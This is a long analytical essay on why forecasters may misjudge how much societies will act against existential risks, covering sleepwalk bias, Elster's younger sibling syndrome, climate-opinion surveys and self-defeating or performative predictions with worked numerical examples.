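# Predicting collective inattention and inaction toward existential risks

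## The claim that people expect too much inaction

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). This covers extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that defining the risk by lost value instead of extinction rests on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not hold. On either definition, how bad the risk is depends partly on what people do about it.

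Any estimate of such a risk therefore includes a guess about behaviour. In *#72* (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, Ord put the total risk for this century at about one in six. His figure assumes that humanity will recognise the danger and take serious steps against it. If people carried on as usual, he thinks the risk would be about twice as high. A forecaster who agreed with Ord about pathogens, warheads and computers, but expected less effort from governments, would have to move from one in six towards one in three.

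Some forecasters expect people to do very little about existential risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would kill everyone, write in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a minimal or unserious response would not surprise them even after a large and fairly unambiguous scare. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* cites the opposite expectation, that politicians and the public would crack down on AI companies once the danger became real, as a main reason for having thought extinction unlikely. In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert proposed that people who expect a feeble response are, on average, mistaken.

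### Noticing, acting and the benchmark

Inattention is a failure to notice a risk, or to give it priority over competing concerns. Inaction is a failure to respond, whether or not anyone noticed. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues in a report on slow threats that such problems seldom move people to act even when they attract attention. Conversely, a few specialists can deal with a hazard that most of the public never hears about. A forecast of inattention therefore needs different evidence from a forecast of inaction.

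Inaction also has to be measured against a benchmark. A society always does something, and always less than it could have done, so asking only whether people "acted" has no useful answer. A forecaster can instead specify a response and a deadline, and define inaction as the share of that response that people fail to deliver in time. If the benchmark is to strengthen 1,000 dams by 2040 and engineers finish 700 by then, inaction is 0.3. If the benchmark were 700 dams, the same work would put inaction at zero.

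Climate policy shows the same ambiguity. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, lists forty years of climate efforts: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars for mitigation, and mandatory financial disclosures. Chatonsky judges these efforts insufficient but also calls them enormous compared with the response to AI. Both judgments can be right because they use different benchmarks. Anyone who cites climate change as proof that humanity does or does not ignore serious risks should first state their benchmark.

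### Schubert's argument

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argues that forecasters tend to assume people will walk into disaster as if asleep, which he calls sleepwalk bias. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, and others foresaw environmental ruin, exhausted resources or chaos from the Y2K computer bug. Schubert says that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked with determination and ingenuity to prevent it, and that the forecasters did not account for this work. His claim is about the average case. He told a commenter that he does not deny that sleepwalking occurs, but thinks it occurs less often than people suppose.

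He suggests two main causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. A forecaster can project rising consumption against a fixed stock of some metal just by extending a line. To include the response, the forecaster also has to consider prices, substitutes, new mines, laws and inventions, and the order in which these arrive. Schubert touched on a similar idea in an earlier post, *The Argument from Crisis and Pessimism Bias*, where he argued that campaigners find it persuasive to say a problem is getting worse, partly because listeners assume that existing trends will continue.

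The other cause is that people confuse predictions with warnings. Schubert uses "prediction" to mean what the speaker would bet on, all things considered, including how people will respond. A warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless someone takes appropriate action. "This town will flood within ten years" could be either. If the town then builds a wall that prevents the flood, the statement was right as a warning but wrong as a prediction. Schubert thinks that people slide between the two meanings without noticing, and that the resulting mix of prediction and warning is too pessimistic when read as a bet. He adds that speakers may have a motive for this. Listeners know that some action will be taken, so a flat prediction of disaster may move them more than "disaster will follow if nobody acts". *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that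 builds on his, recommends making more conditional predictions, which state the response they assume.

Whether forecasters are biased depends on which of these causes is at work. Those who extrapolate because reasoning about responses is hard have wrong beliefs, but those who are issuing warnings may have sound beliefs, and the mistake is then made by whoever treats the warning as a prediction. One commenter under Schubert's post pointed out that Thomas Malthus, a stock example of the failed prophet, said food would run short if population grew without limit, which he did not think had to happen. Treating him as an example of sleepwalk bias ignores that condition.

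Schubert draws a modest conclusion from this about existential risk. People with the bias may be too pessimistic, because they overlook the enormous efforts that others will make to avoid an existential disaster. If those who study existential risk share the bias, that is a reason to worry somewhat less. But it is a *pro tanto* reason, which other considerations may outweigh, and Schubert allows that these people have thought about existential risk for a long time and may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. He also doesn't want anyone to relax, because the stakes are very large, existential risk was in his view neglected, and optimistic predictions can be as self-defeating as pessimistic ones, since fewer people act if everybody trusts that somebody else will.

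### Where sleepwalking is likelier

The first version of the post treated disasters more or less alike. After the comments came in, Schubert added a passage, dated 24 April 2016, on when to expect real sleepwalking. He thinks it is presumably more likely under five conditions:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will occur, or the people who matter cannot easily observe it. He cites the financial crisis and, possibly, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do).
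3. People can observe the danger in some sense, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. His example is climate change.
4. Conflict gets in the way, as before the First World War, or free-riding does, as with climate change, where each country gains from the efforts of others and would rather not pay for its own.
5. The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

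Schubert groups speed, poor visibility and, in a way, low salience as factors that affect whether people observe the disaster in time, and conflict, free-riding and technical difficulty as factors that affect whether they can act once they have identified it. This division roughly matches the one between inattention and inaction. Speed fits it least well, since people can see a fast disaster clearly and still lack the time to respond. Climate change appears twice, which shows that one risk can meet several conditions. Schubert doesn't weight the conditions or test them, so the list is a set of plausible suggestions, and we can't tell from it whether, say, free-riding on a visible problem is worse than a slight shortage of time.

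The list also leads Schubert to guess that people do not distinguish enough between disasters where sleepwalking is plausible and disasters where it is not, so their predictions of sleepwalking vary less than actual sleepwalking does. Together with his claim about the average, this means that forecasters overestimate inaction more often than not but sometimes underestimate it.

A hypothetical example shows why the second claim matters in practice. Suppose that actual inaction on four risks is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, while forecasters predict 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The average prediction is 0.525 and the average outcome is 0.35, so the forecasters are too pessimistic overall, but they are too optimistic by 0.2 on the worst risk. If they then learn about sleepwalk bias and subtract 0.175 from every prediction, their average becomes exactly right, but their error on the worst risk grows from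 0.2 to 0.375. For existential risks, where a single failure may be final, the larger error on the worst risk outweighs the better average. This is also why Schubert advises modeling the amount of sleepwalking carefully for each risk, which general optimism cannot replace.

Schubert's wording needs correcting, because predictions can vary less than outcomes without being mistaken. A forecaster who cannot tell four risks apart *should* give all four the same number. In general, the variance of outcomes equals the variance of the best available predictions plus the variance that the available information cannot explain, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predictions will vary less than the outcomes. To show an error, Schubert needs his stronger claim, that people fail to differentiate *sufficiently* because they don't use available information that would separate the risks. The five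 conditions are his candidates for that information, but his post offers no data on whether they separate the disasters that people averted from those they did not.

### Adams's law

A commenter compared Schubert's idea with a bolder one, the "law of slow-moving disasters" proposed by Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*. In the interview printed with *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"*, Adams states the law as "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". He infers that the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, will probably turn out all right. His examples elsewhere include Malthusian famine, nuclear war, the end of oil and the American national debt.

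Schubert replied that Adams was making an all-things-considered claim and that he himself was not. One clear case of a disaster that people foresaw and failed to stop would refute Adams's law, which covers any such disaster, but not Schubert's claim, which is about averages. Readers of the review soon offered cases, including overfishing, tobacco, the African slave trade, and antibiotic resistance, though the outcome of the last is still uncertain. Readers of Schubert's post also questioned the supporting examples. One remarked that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse, after several near-launches of nuclear weapons, surprised everyone, and so was hardly a case of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it.

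The argument over tobacco is the most instructive because the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. One commenter held that American regulation and education had cut the death toll within a few decades and that poorer countries would probably follow. Another answered that smoking had been known to be deadly for at least six decades, yet deaths worldwide were still rising. This commenter thought they should have peaked by 2000, since deaths in rich countries were already falling by then. Inaction looks small when judged by the American decline but large when judged by the worldwide toll. Adams's law specifies neither a place nor a date, so it gives no basis for choosing between these benchmarks.

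Adams's defenders could rescue the law by narrowing "see coming", and one of them said that Adams plainly did not mean dangers only vaguely known to scattered officials. That is a fair reading. But if the phrase is narrowed much further, no disaster could count against the law, because any disaster that people failed to fix would be treated as one they had not properly seen. The Wilson Center's view that slow problems seldom spur people to act, even once noticed, directly contradicts the law. None of these objections refutes Schubert's weaker claim, but that claim is much harder to test.

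### What would count as evidence

Another commenter pointed out the main difficulty to Schubert. Testing whether sleepwalk bias exists would require a representative sample of predictions and warnings, along with their outcomes, which is hard to gather. The commenter could think of disasters that people had averted and others that had happened despite warnings, arguably including climate change. Schubert's own examples are not a representative sample either, because he chose them to illustrate the bias, and a list of famous failed prophecies will always make forecasters look too pessimistic. Existential risks distort the record further, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

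A list of famous disasters does not show that people expect too little inaction, either. One reader offered four as instances of "anti-sleepwalk bias": the First World War, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert asked whether these were cases of sleepwalking or cases in which people had wrongly predicted that somebody would act. Only the latter bear on his claim. If contemporaries expected the diplomats of 1914 to blunder into war, and the diplomats did, then the forecast was correct and there was no bias in either direction. Identifying a bias requires evidence of both what people expected others to do and what those others did, and popular lists of catastrophes nearly always supply only the second.

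A usable sample would also have to show whether the speaker was predicting or warning, and whether the danger was real. One sceptic commenting on the post suggested that Adams's examples were mostly media hysterics and asked how many had been actual slow-moving disasters. This is also a problem for Schubert's argument. If a forecast of doom fails because the danger was never real, the forecaster overrated the hazard, and the episode is no evidence of how hard people work when a hazard is genuine.

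There are three separate questions. The first is whether the average prediction of inaction is too high, and answering it requires a fair sample of recorded expectations, with a benchmark for each. The second is whether predictions vary enough from one risk to another, which they might not even if the average were exactly right. The third is whether a model built on factors such as speed, visibility, salience, conflict and technical difficulty can predict inaction better than unaided judgement does. Schubert asked for such modelling but did not attempt it, and a forecaster could accept both of his claims and still not know what number to give for the next pandemic.

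## Why forecasters misjudge how others will respond

Anyone who forecasts inaction has to imagine what many people will do in circumstances that have not arisen yet. Schubert thinks forecasters often skip this step because extending a trend is easier. Other writers have described the same shortcut in charity, farming and politics, and their examples show more precisely where it goes wrong.

### Holding everyone else still

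In *General equilibrium thinking*, Tadepalli (2022) compares two ways of deciding how to do good. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and careers. In partial equilibrium thinking, a person picks the best action by assuming that everyone else's actions will stay the same. In general equilibrium thinking, the person assumes that others will adjust in response. He says that effective altruists use both, but use partial equilibrium thinking much more often.

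One of his examples is 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice and considers how many people already work in a field. Thousands of readers may follow the same recommendation, so the advice could turn a field with too few people into one with too many. Another is the physician Paul Farmer, who treated tuberculosis when treatment was extremely poor value for money. His work brought the cost down until treatment could compete with the leading health programmes. An analyst who assumed the cost would stay the same would have advised him not to start.

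Other people's responses can also reduce an action's effect. Suppose a dollar donated for malaria bednets does X units of good but prompts a government to move Z dollars from malaria to tuberculosis, where each dollar does Y units. If the government's money would have done as much good per dollar on malaria as the donor's, the donation's net effect is X + Z(Y − X). With X = 10, Y = 6 and Z = 0.25, that is 9 units. Tadepalli wants analysts to state these quantities separately so readers can see how much of an estimate depends on a guess about the government.

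In a reply under the essay, Schubert connected this to existential risk. Tadepalli's donors overlook how others will react to them, whereas Schubert was concerned with how people react to new evidence, such as a warning shot (a smaller harmful event that shows a larger danger is real). He added that simple extrapolation also overlooks such reactions. If spending on some risk has grown by 5% a year, a forecaster who projects another 5% allows for change but ignores what governments might spend after a frightening accident.

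David Reinstein, another commenter, objected to the term "general equilibrium" because he thought Tadepalli was describing direct and indirect effects. Tadepalli agreed that the term strictly concerns different markets, but said many economists use it informally for what happens when people readjust. He also thought "indirect effects" was too broad, since it would include an area growing richer because fewer people there have malaria. Reinstein answered that this sounded closer to general equilibrium in the traditional sense, and suggested borrowing a term from game theory instead, perhaps from sequential games, in which players move in turn.

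Reinstein's suggestion is better for forecasting disasters. An equilibrium describes where behaviour settles, but a forecaster also needs to know whether it settles before the disaster, which depends on who acts when. "Fixed-behaviour reasoning" is a plainer name for the mistake, and people can use it without accepting a theory of markets.

### The younger sibling syndrome

Schubert's reply also cited the social theorist Jon Elster, who thinks people generally underestimate how much others adapt. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, calls this the younger sibling syndrome, after a remark by the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty that we spontaneously view other people as younger siblings. We know from introspection that we deliberate and have doubts, but we do not easily credit others with the same capacity.

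His main example is the hog cycle. Farmers must decide a year ahead how many hogs to raise. Each expects this year's price to last and adjusts his own output to it, while tacitly assuming that the other farmers will repeat what they did last year. To use invented numbers, suppose that buyers want 120 − P hogs at a price of P dollars, and that farmers raise one hog for every $2 of last year's price. The market balances at $80, with 40 hogs. If a shortage pushes the price to $100, farmers raise 50 hogs the next year and can sell them all only at $70. The year after that, they raise 35, and the price climbs to $85.

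Let s be the number of extra hogs that farmers supply for each extra dollar, and d the number by which buyers reduce their demand. Each year's distance from the balancing price is then −s/d times the previous year's. Here s/d is one half, so the swings shrink, but they would grow if s were larger than d. Someone who extrapolated from the price of 100 would have predicted a lasting shortage one year before a glut, much like the people Schubert had in mind who predicted that resources would run out.

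Elster finds the same mistake among voters. A left-wing Socialist who expects an easy Socialist victory may vote Communist to pull the Socialists leftwards, without asking whether others plan to do the same. If enough of them do, the Communists win. Jacques Chirac may have made the same mistake when he called early elections in France in 1997. Elster suggests that he lost his majority possibly because he did not foresee that voters would infer his beliefs from his decision.

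Many of Elster's other examples give less reason to hope that people will avert disasters. Under Roman law, a man who stole one horse or ox was a cattle thief, but a man who stole fewer than four pigs or ten sheep was not. A commentator remarked that one would expect thefts of three pigs or eight sheep to become unusually common. Cities build highways to relieve congestion, but more people drive and the roads stay as jammed as before. When Chicago's school system began punishing badly performing schools in 1996, teachers inflated grades. In each case people adapted more cleverly than the planners had allowed for, and the planners' problem remained or grew worse.

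The syndrome can therefore make a forecast too pessimistic or too optimistic. A forecaster who underrates people's ability to adapt will overestimate inaction when people adapt in ways that reduce the danger, and underestimate it when they evade the measures meant to reduce the danger. A firm facing a new safety rule, for example, might design a safer product, or it might relabel the old one so that the rule no longer applies.

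### What people think others would support

Elster gives examples of the mistake but doesn't measure how common it is. Surveys about climate policy come closer to measuring this, because researchers can compare what people think others want with what those people say they want.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 American adults for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. They asked each person what percentage of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about climate change, and what percentage would support each of several policies. They compared the guesses with polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words. Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of respondents guessed too low.

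Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* describes a larger survey that found a similar gap across 125 countries. In 2021 and 2022, Gallup World Poll interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 other people in their country would be willing to.

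| What people were asked about | Where | Actual share (%) | Average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about climate change | United States | 66 | 43 |
| A carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned through tax breaks | United States | 67 | 37 |
| Renewable energy on public land | United States | 80 | 43 |
| The Green New Deal | United States | 66 | 38 |
| Giving 1% of household income | 125 countries | 69 | 43 |

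Part of the gap could come from uncertainty. People who have no idea may answer 50%, which is too low whenever the true figure is above half, and Sparkman and colleagues found answers bunched around 50% and 25%. But uncertainty can't explain the whole gap, because the average guesses were below 50%. In the global survey, the average guess was also lower than the actual share in every country, including the eleven where at most half of respondents said they would pay.

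Sparkman and colleagues consider several other explanations. People tend to assume that others agree with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, and Republicans did estimate support 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats did. But Democrats also put support below half. Perceptions of public opinion can also lag decades behind actual opinion, especially when people have changed their minds but the law has not changed. This lag could mislead someone forecasting inaction, who may infer from the absence of a law that nobody wants one.

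The "actual" figures may also be unreliable, because they record what people say about themselves, and agreeing with an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying. The global survey asked how many others *are* willing to pay, so a respondent who answered 43 may have been allowing for people who say they would pay but wouldn't. That answer might predict real payments better than the 69% figure does. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than those who did not. Their answers were evidently related to their behavior, but making a larger one-off donation is a much smaller commitment than giving up 1% of one's income every month.

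Even if the gap is entirely real, people who underestimate support for action do not necessarily overestimate inaction. Neither survey asked anyone to predict what a government would do. Scientific American's *Climate Change Actions Are Far More Popular Than People in U.S. Realize* appeared shortly after the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law with moderate climate measures, and noted that people commonly reacted to the law by asking why it had taken so long. A forecaster who guessed in 2015 that only 40% of Americans wanted a major climate law, and therefore predicted that none would pass by 2020, would have underestimated public support but still predicted correctly what Congress would do.

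The two errors can be in opposite directions, so a forecaster can be too pessimistic about public opinion but too optimistic about the outcome. Suppose someone guesses that public support is 40% and predicts inaction of 0.6. If support is really 67% but legislators deliver only a tenth of the benchmark response, inaction is 0.9.

False beliefs about support may also cause some of the inaction. In a Princeton University article (2022), Sparkman says people tend to conform to what they think others believe, which would weaken actual support. In the global survey, each extra percentage point in a person's guess went with a 0.46-point higher probability that the person was willing to pay. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willingness probably also affects the guess, since willing people may assume that others resemble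 them, so 12 is likely too high.

A small increase in open dissent can lead everyone else to join. Elster imagines a group of 100 people in which 20 openly reject the prevailing view. Another 10 would join them if they saw at least 25 dissenters, 15 more if they saw 35, and the remaining 55 if they saw 50. Nobody joins, because there are only 20 dissenters. But if 5 new dissenters replace 5 of the most conformist members, there are 25 dissenters, which is enough to bring in the 10, then the 15, then everybody else. A forecaster who tracked only open dissent would see it rise from 20 to 25 and have no reason to expect the other 75 to follow.

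Norway's 1972 referendum on joining the Common Market is a real case of hidden opinion. The government, the main parties and the major newspapers all favoured entry, but a majority voted against it. Elster thinks opinion polls probably changed the outcome, because without them each opponent would have thought they were in a small minority.

### Expecting too much of other people

Forecasters can also rate other people too highly. Elster suggests, more tentatively, that there is an "older sibling syndrome" in which other people seem more mature and self-possessed than they are, because we feel our own fears but not theirs. His example is an experiment in which students read an almost incomprehensible article. They could ask the experimenter for help, but none did, because they would have risked embarrassment. Each student seems to have believed that the others didn't ask because they had understood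 the article. A citizen who assumes that calm ministry officials must have a plan is reasoning in much the same way.

Wishful thinking may add to this. Elster's impression from casual observation is that individuals believe what they hope more often than what they fear. But in the episodes he reviews from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century France, the rumours that changed people's behaviour were almost always frightening. Peasants, for example, cut their grain before it was ripe to save it from brigands who did not exist. Someone who is privately hopeful about a danger could therefore underestimate how drastically a frightened population will act.

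Neglect of coordination problems is harder to correct, because a forecaster can fall into it by overapplying the lesson of the hog cycle. Having learned that people are cleverer than we tend to assume, the forecaster may conclude, with Adams, that they will fix any disaster they foresee. Elster's discussion of overfishing, overgrazing and deforestation shows why people may fail to prevent a disaster even when they foresee it. Suppose ten boats share a fishery, and an extra day at sea earns a boat $100 but costs each of the ten, itself included, $20 in future catch. Going out leaves that boat $80 better off whatever the others do. If all ten go out, each earns $100 but loses $200 in future catch.

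Hog farmers can stop making their mistake once they understand one another. If they all expect a price of 80, they raise 40 hogs and the price is 80. But fishermen who understand one another perfectly will still overfish, because overfishing is still the best choice for each of them. To predict what the fishermen will do, a forecaster has to ask whether they can make and enforce an agreement, and assuming that they are intelligent doesn't answer that question.

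### Are specialists any better?

Davies and Roy-Stang argue in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025) that AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers may be prone to many familiar biases. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people who judge risks by what comes easily to mind may underrate this one, while people who hear constant predictions of doom may overrate it. But they chose these biases for their apparent relevance and propose studies to test whether they operate as expected, so their review supplies hypotheses about specialists. Both biases also concern the size of the danger, so a specialist without them could still misjudge what governments will do.

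The underlying psychology is also somewhat uncertain. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* predicts that biases will impair judgements about AI risk, but warns that many experiments on cognitive bias have failed to replicate. A bias that psychologists reported in the laboratory may not exist, let alone affect a particular profession.

Fixed-behaviour reasoning is the error that specialists have most reason to worry about. Many work in or near effective altruism, where, if Tadepalli is right, people habitually ask what one more person or dollar would achieve given what everyone else is doing. This question makes sense for a small donor, but the habit could carry over into forecasts of whole societies' behaviour. Not every specialist makes this mistake. Ord's estimate, for example, allows for a serious response.

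The closest evidence on how well forecasters judge public support is about congressional staffers. Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier research in which many staffers underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts, even though following public opinion is part of their job. Specialists in existential risk seldom do that work, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to judge public support better. They are probably less likely than most people to overlook coordination problems, since arms races and free-riding are standard topics in their field, but that familiarity might also lead them to see such problems where a simple agreement would work.

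To find out whether specialists predict responses better than other people do, researchers would have to ask both groups to predict the same measurable response to the same danger, such as how much a government will spend on vaccine factories by a given date. The specialists might well be more accurate about the size of the danger but less accurate about the size of the response, because knowing how a virus spreads is little help in predicting a budget.

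## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

If a researcher asks people to predict how much a government will spend on vaccine factories and publishes their answers, ministers may read them and spend a different amount. She can avoid this by keeping the answers secret until the government has spent the money. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem ruined economic forecasting altogether. He thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so turn out wrong.

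### Public predictions that come true

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction about prices would still come true. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three concluded that Morgenstern was too pessimistic, because a correct public prediction exists, at least in principle, if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and changes continuously with the prediction.

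Let p be the announced probability of a disaster, and let the response function R(p) be the probability after people have heard the announcement and reacted. A public prediction is correct if p = R(p), since it then remains true after people respond to it.

Simon's argument can be shown on a graph with the announced probability p on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability R(p) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two probabilities are equal along the diagonal. The curve for R starts on or above the diagonal, because R(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because R(1) is at most 1. If R is continuous, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one announced probability equals the probability that results from announcing it.

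Suppose the risk of some disaster is 0.40 if nobody responds, and a forecast of p leads people to reduce it to R(p) = 0.40(1 − 0.75p). If a forecaster announces 0.40, people reduce the risk to 0.28. If she announces 0.10, they do less and the risk is 0.37. The only correct forecast is the solution to p = 0.40 − 0.30p, which is 0.40/1.30, or about 0.31.

She could also find this number by trial and error if she could revise her forecast while the danger lasted. Starting from 0.40, she would announce 0.28, then 0.32, then 0.31, and each error would be 0.3 times the size of the previous one, in the opposite direction. As in the hog cycle, her errors would grow if people responded so strongly that R fell by more than p rose, even though a correct forecast existed.

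The theorem doesn't tell the forecaster how to find R. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that she would have to know every relationship in the system, including how far people will believe her. If they believe her only enough to respond half as strongly, R(p) becomes 0.40(1 − 0.375p) and the correct forecast rises to 0.35. Past forecasts may not reveal R either. In prediction markets, according to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a public probability can make the likely winner's supporters complacent, motivate the opposition, draw in people who want to back the winner, or have several of these effects at once, and researchers often cannot separate them. If a market puts an outcome at 0.85 and it fails to happen, it may be unclear whether the market was wrong or people's reaction to the forecast changed the outcome.

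Economists have also disagreed about how often a correct public prediction exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct one may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating prediction.

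Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not be the most useful one. In the example, announcing 0.31 is accurate, but announcing 1.00 would reduce the risk to 0.10. A forecaster who cares more about saving lives than about her track record therefore has a reason to exaggerate, at least the first time.

### A forecast nobody can get right

People sometimes respond only when the predicted risk reaches a threshold. Suppose a government runs an emergency programme if the published risk is at least 0.20 and otherwise does nothing. The programme reduces the risk from 0.40 to 0.05.

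| Announced probability | Resulting risk, gradual response | Resulting risk, threshold response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With the threshold, every announcement is wrong. Any figure below 0.20 is too low, because the government does nothing and the risk stays at 0.40. Any figure of 0.20 or more is too high, because the programme brings the risk down to 0.05. The response function jumps at 0.20, so it never meets the diagonal. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example, in which policymakers impose social distancing only if forecasters predict many COVID-19 cases, and notes that people sometimes call this the prophet's dilemma.

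One commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* thought such cases unusual. A friend determined to prove you wrong about his half-marathon time can always do so, but degrees of warming do not behave like that. The forecaster's uncertainty can also make a correct forecast possible. Suppose she knows only that the government's threshold for action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25. Announcing about 0.206 then gives a 56% chance of action and an overall risk of 0.206, so her forecast is correct given what she knows. She has very little room for error, though, because announcing 0.19 would make the risk 0.26, and announcing 0.22 would make it about 0.16.

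A prediction about what people will do can change what they do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as they expect most others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If a newspaper predicts that hardly anyone will help to strengthen a dyke, hermits will help because they expect a shortage of volunteers, while trackers will stay at home. In Palacio-Vera's model, if a group of trackers fully believes a forecaster, the forecaster can make a correct public prediction even where no correct private one is possible. So when a famous expert correctly predicts that nobody will act on some risk, the prediction may have caused part of the inaction.

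### Splitting the forecast

A forecaster can avoid the prophet's dilemma by publishing separate probabilities for what happens with and without action. If a is the chance that people act, r₁ the risk if they do and r₀ the risk if they do not, then

overall risk = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

In the threshold example, r₁ is 0.05 and r₀ is 0.40. Both numbers stay correct whatever the government does after reading them, because the announcement affects the disaster only by changing whether the programme runs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes this kind of forecast when it projects temperatures under different scenarios for air pollution.

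Boeken and colleagues prove that, if a forecaster knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the announcement cannot affect the outcome except through the conditions she specified. "If the government acts" may be too vague. A frightening forecast could lead the government to run a larger programme and citizens to be more careful, so the risk given "action" would still depend on the forecast. A definite benchmark, such as vaccinating 60% of adults by June, removes some of this dependence. If citizens' caution also matters, she has to include it in the condition.

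The word "if" in a forecast can also mislead, because the risk in cases where governments choose to act can differ from the risk if they acted in every case. Suppose half of all new pathogens are severe and half are mild. Without action, the risk of disaster is 70% from a severe pathogen and 10% from a mild one; with action, it is 20% and 2%. If governments act only against severe pathogens, disasters follow 20% of the time when they act and 10% of the time when they do not, so action looks harmful. But the average risk would be 11% if they acted against every pathogen and 40% if they never acted. A minister needs these last two figures, and a forecaster should make clear that she is giving them.

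This method helps less with the chance of action, a, which is what a forecast of inaction estimates. Suppose the forecaster also announces an 80% chance that the government will run the programme. Readers can then calculate an overall risk of 0.12, which is below the threshold, so a government that looked only at that figure would do nothing. A more sensible government would compare the 0.40 risk without the programme to the 0.05 risk if it runs, and see that the low overall figure depended on its own effort. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* illustrates this with the footballer Mohamed Salah, who doesn't take a forecast of a Liverpool win to mean that he needn't score.

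Boeken and colleagues mention that some forecasters avoided the problem differently during the pandemic, by predicting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. Such forecasts are easier to get right, but they come too late for anyone who needs time to prevent the predicted outcome.

### Checking forecasts afterwards

Conditional forecasts are also fairer to the forecaster. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a disaster as 1 and no disaster as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster expects a risk of 0.40 without the programme and 0.05 with it, the programme runs, and no disaster follows. She would score 0.16 if she had announced only the 0.40, but her conditional forecast for a world with the programme scores 0.0025. One outcome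 is little evidence for either number, but across many such cases an observer could check whether disasters followed about 5% of the time when governments acted.

The same record would contain no evidence about the 0.40, because nobody sees what would have happened without the programme. Forecasters can exploit this. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker must choose between an option with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first option, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If she falsely gives the first option a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second, so her false forecast is never tested. The second option's result is also easier to predict, so her expected score improves to about 0.19.

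Forecasters can also gain from dishonesty when they announce one overall probability. In the gradual example, a forecaster who wanted the best expected Brier score would announce 0.34, although the risk would then be 0.30. Her exaggeration makes people act, so the disaster becomes both less likely and easier to predict. In this case, that benefits everyone. But if the unmitigated risk were 0.90 and each additional 0.10 in the announcement still reduced the risk by 0.03, she would get the best expected score by understating the risk. She would announce 0.66, and the true risk would be 0.70. An honest forecast of 0.69 would have lowered the risk slightly, to 0.69.

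*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a prediction affects the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the expert believes. In the paper's simulations, the gap often exceeded 5–10%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion and suggests paying experts a fixed fee, with a penalty if an audit finds that they misreported their beliefs. Auditors could do this without waiting for a disaster, but they would need an independent way to tell whether an estimate was honest.

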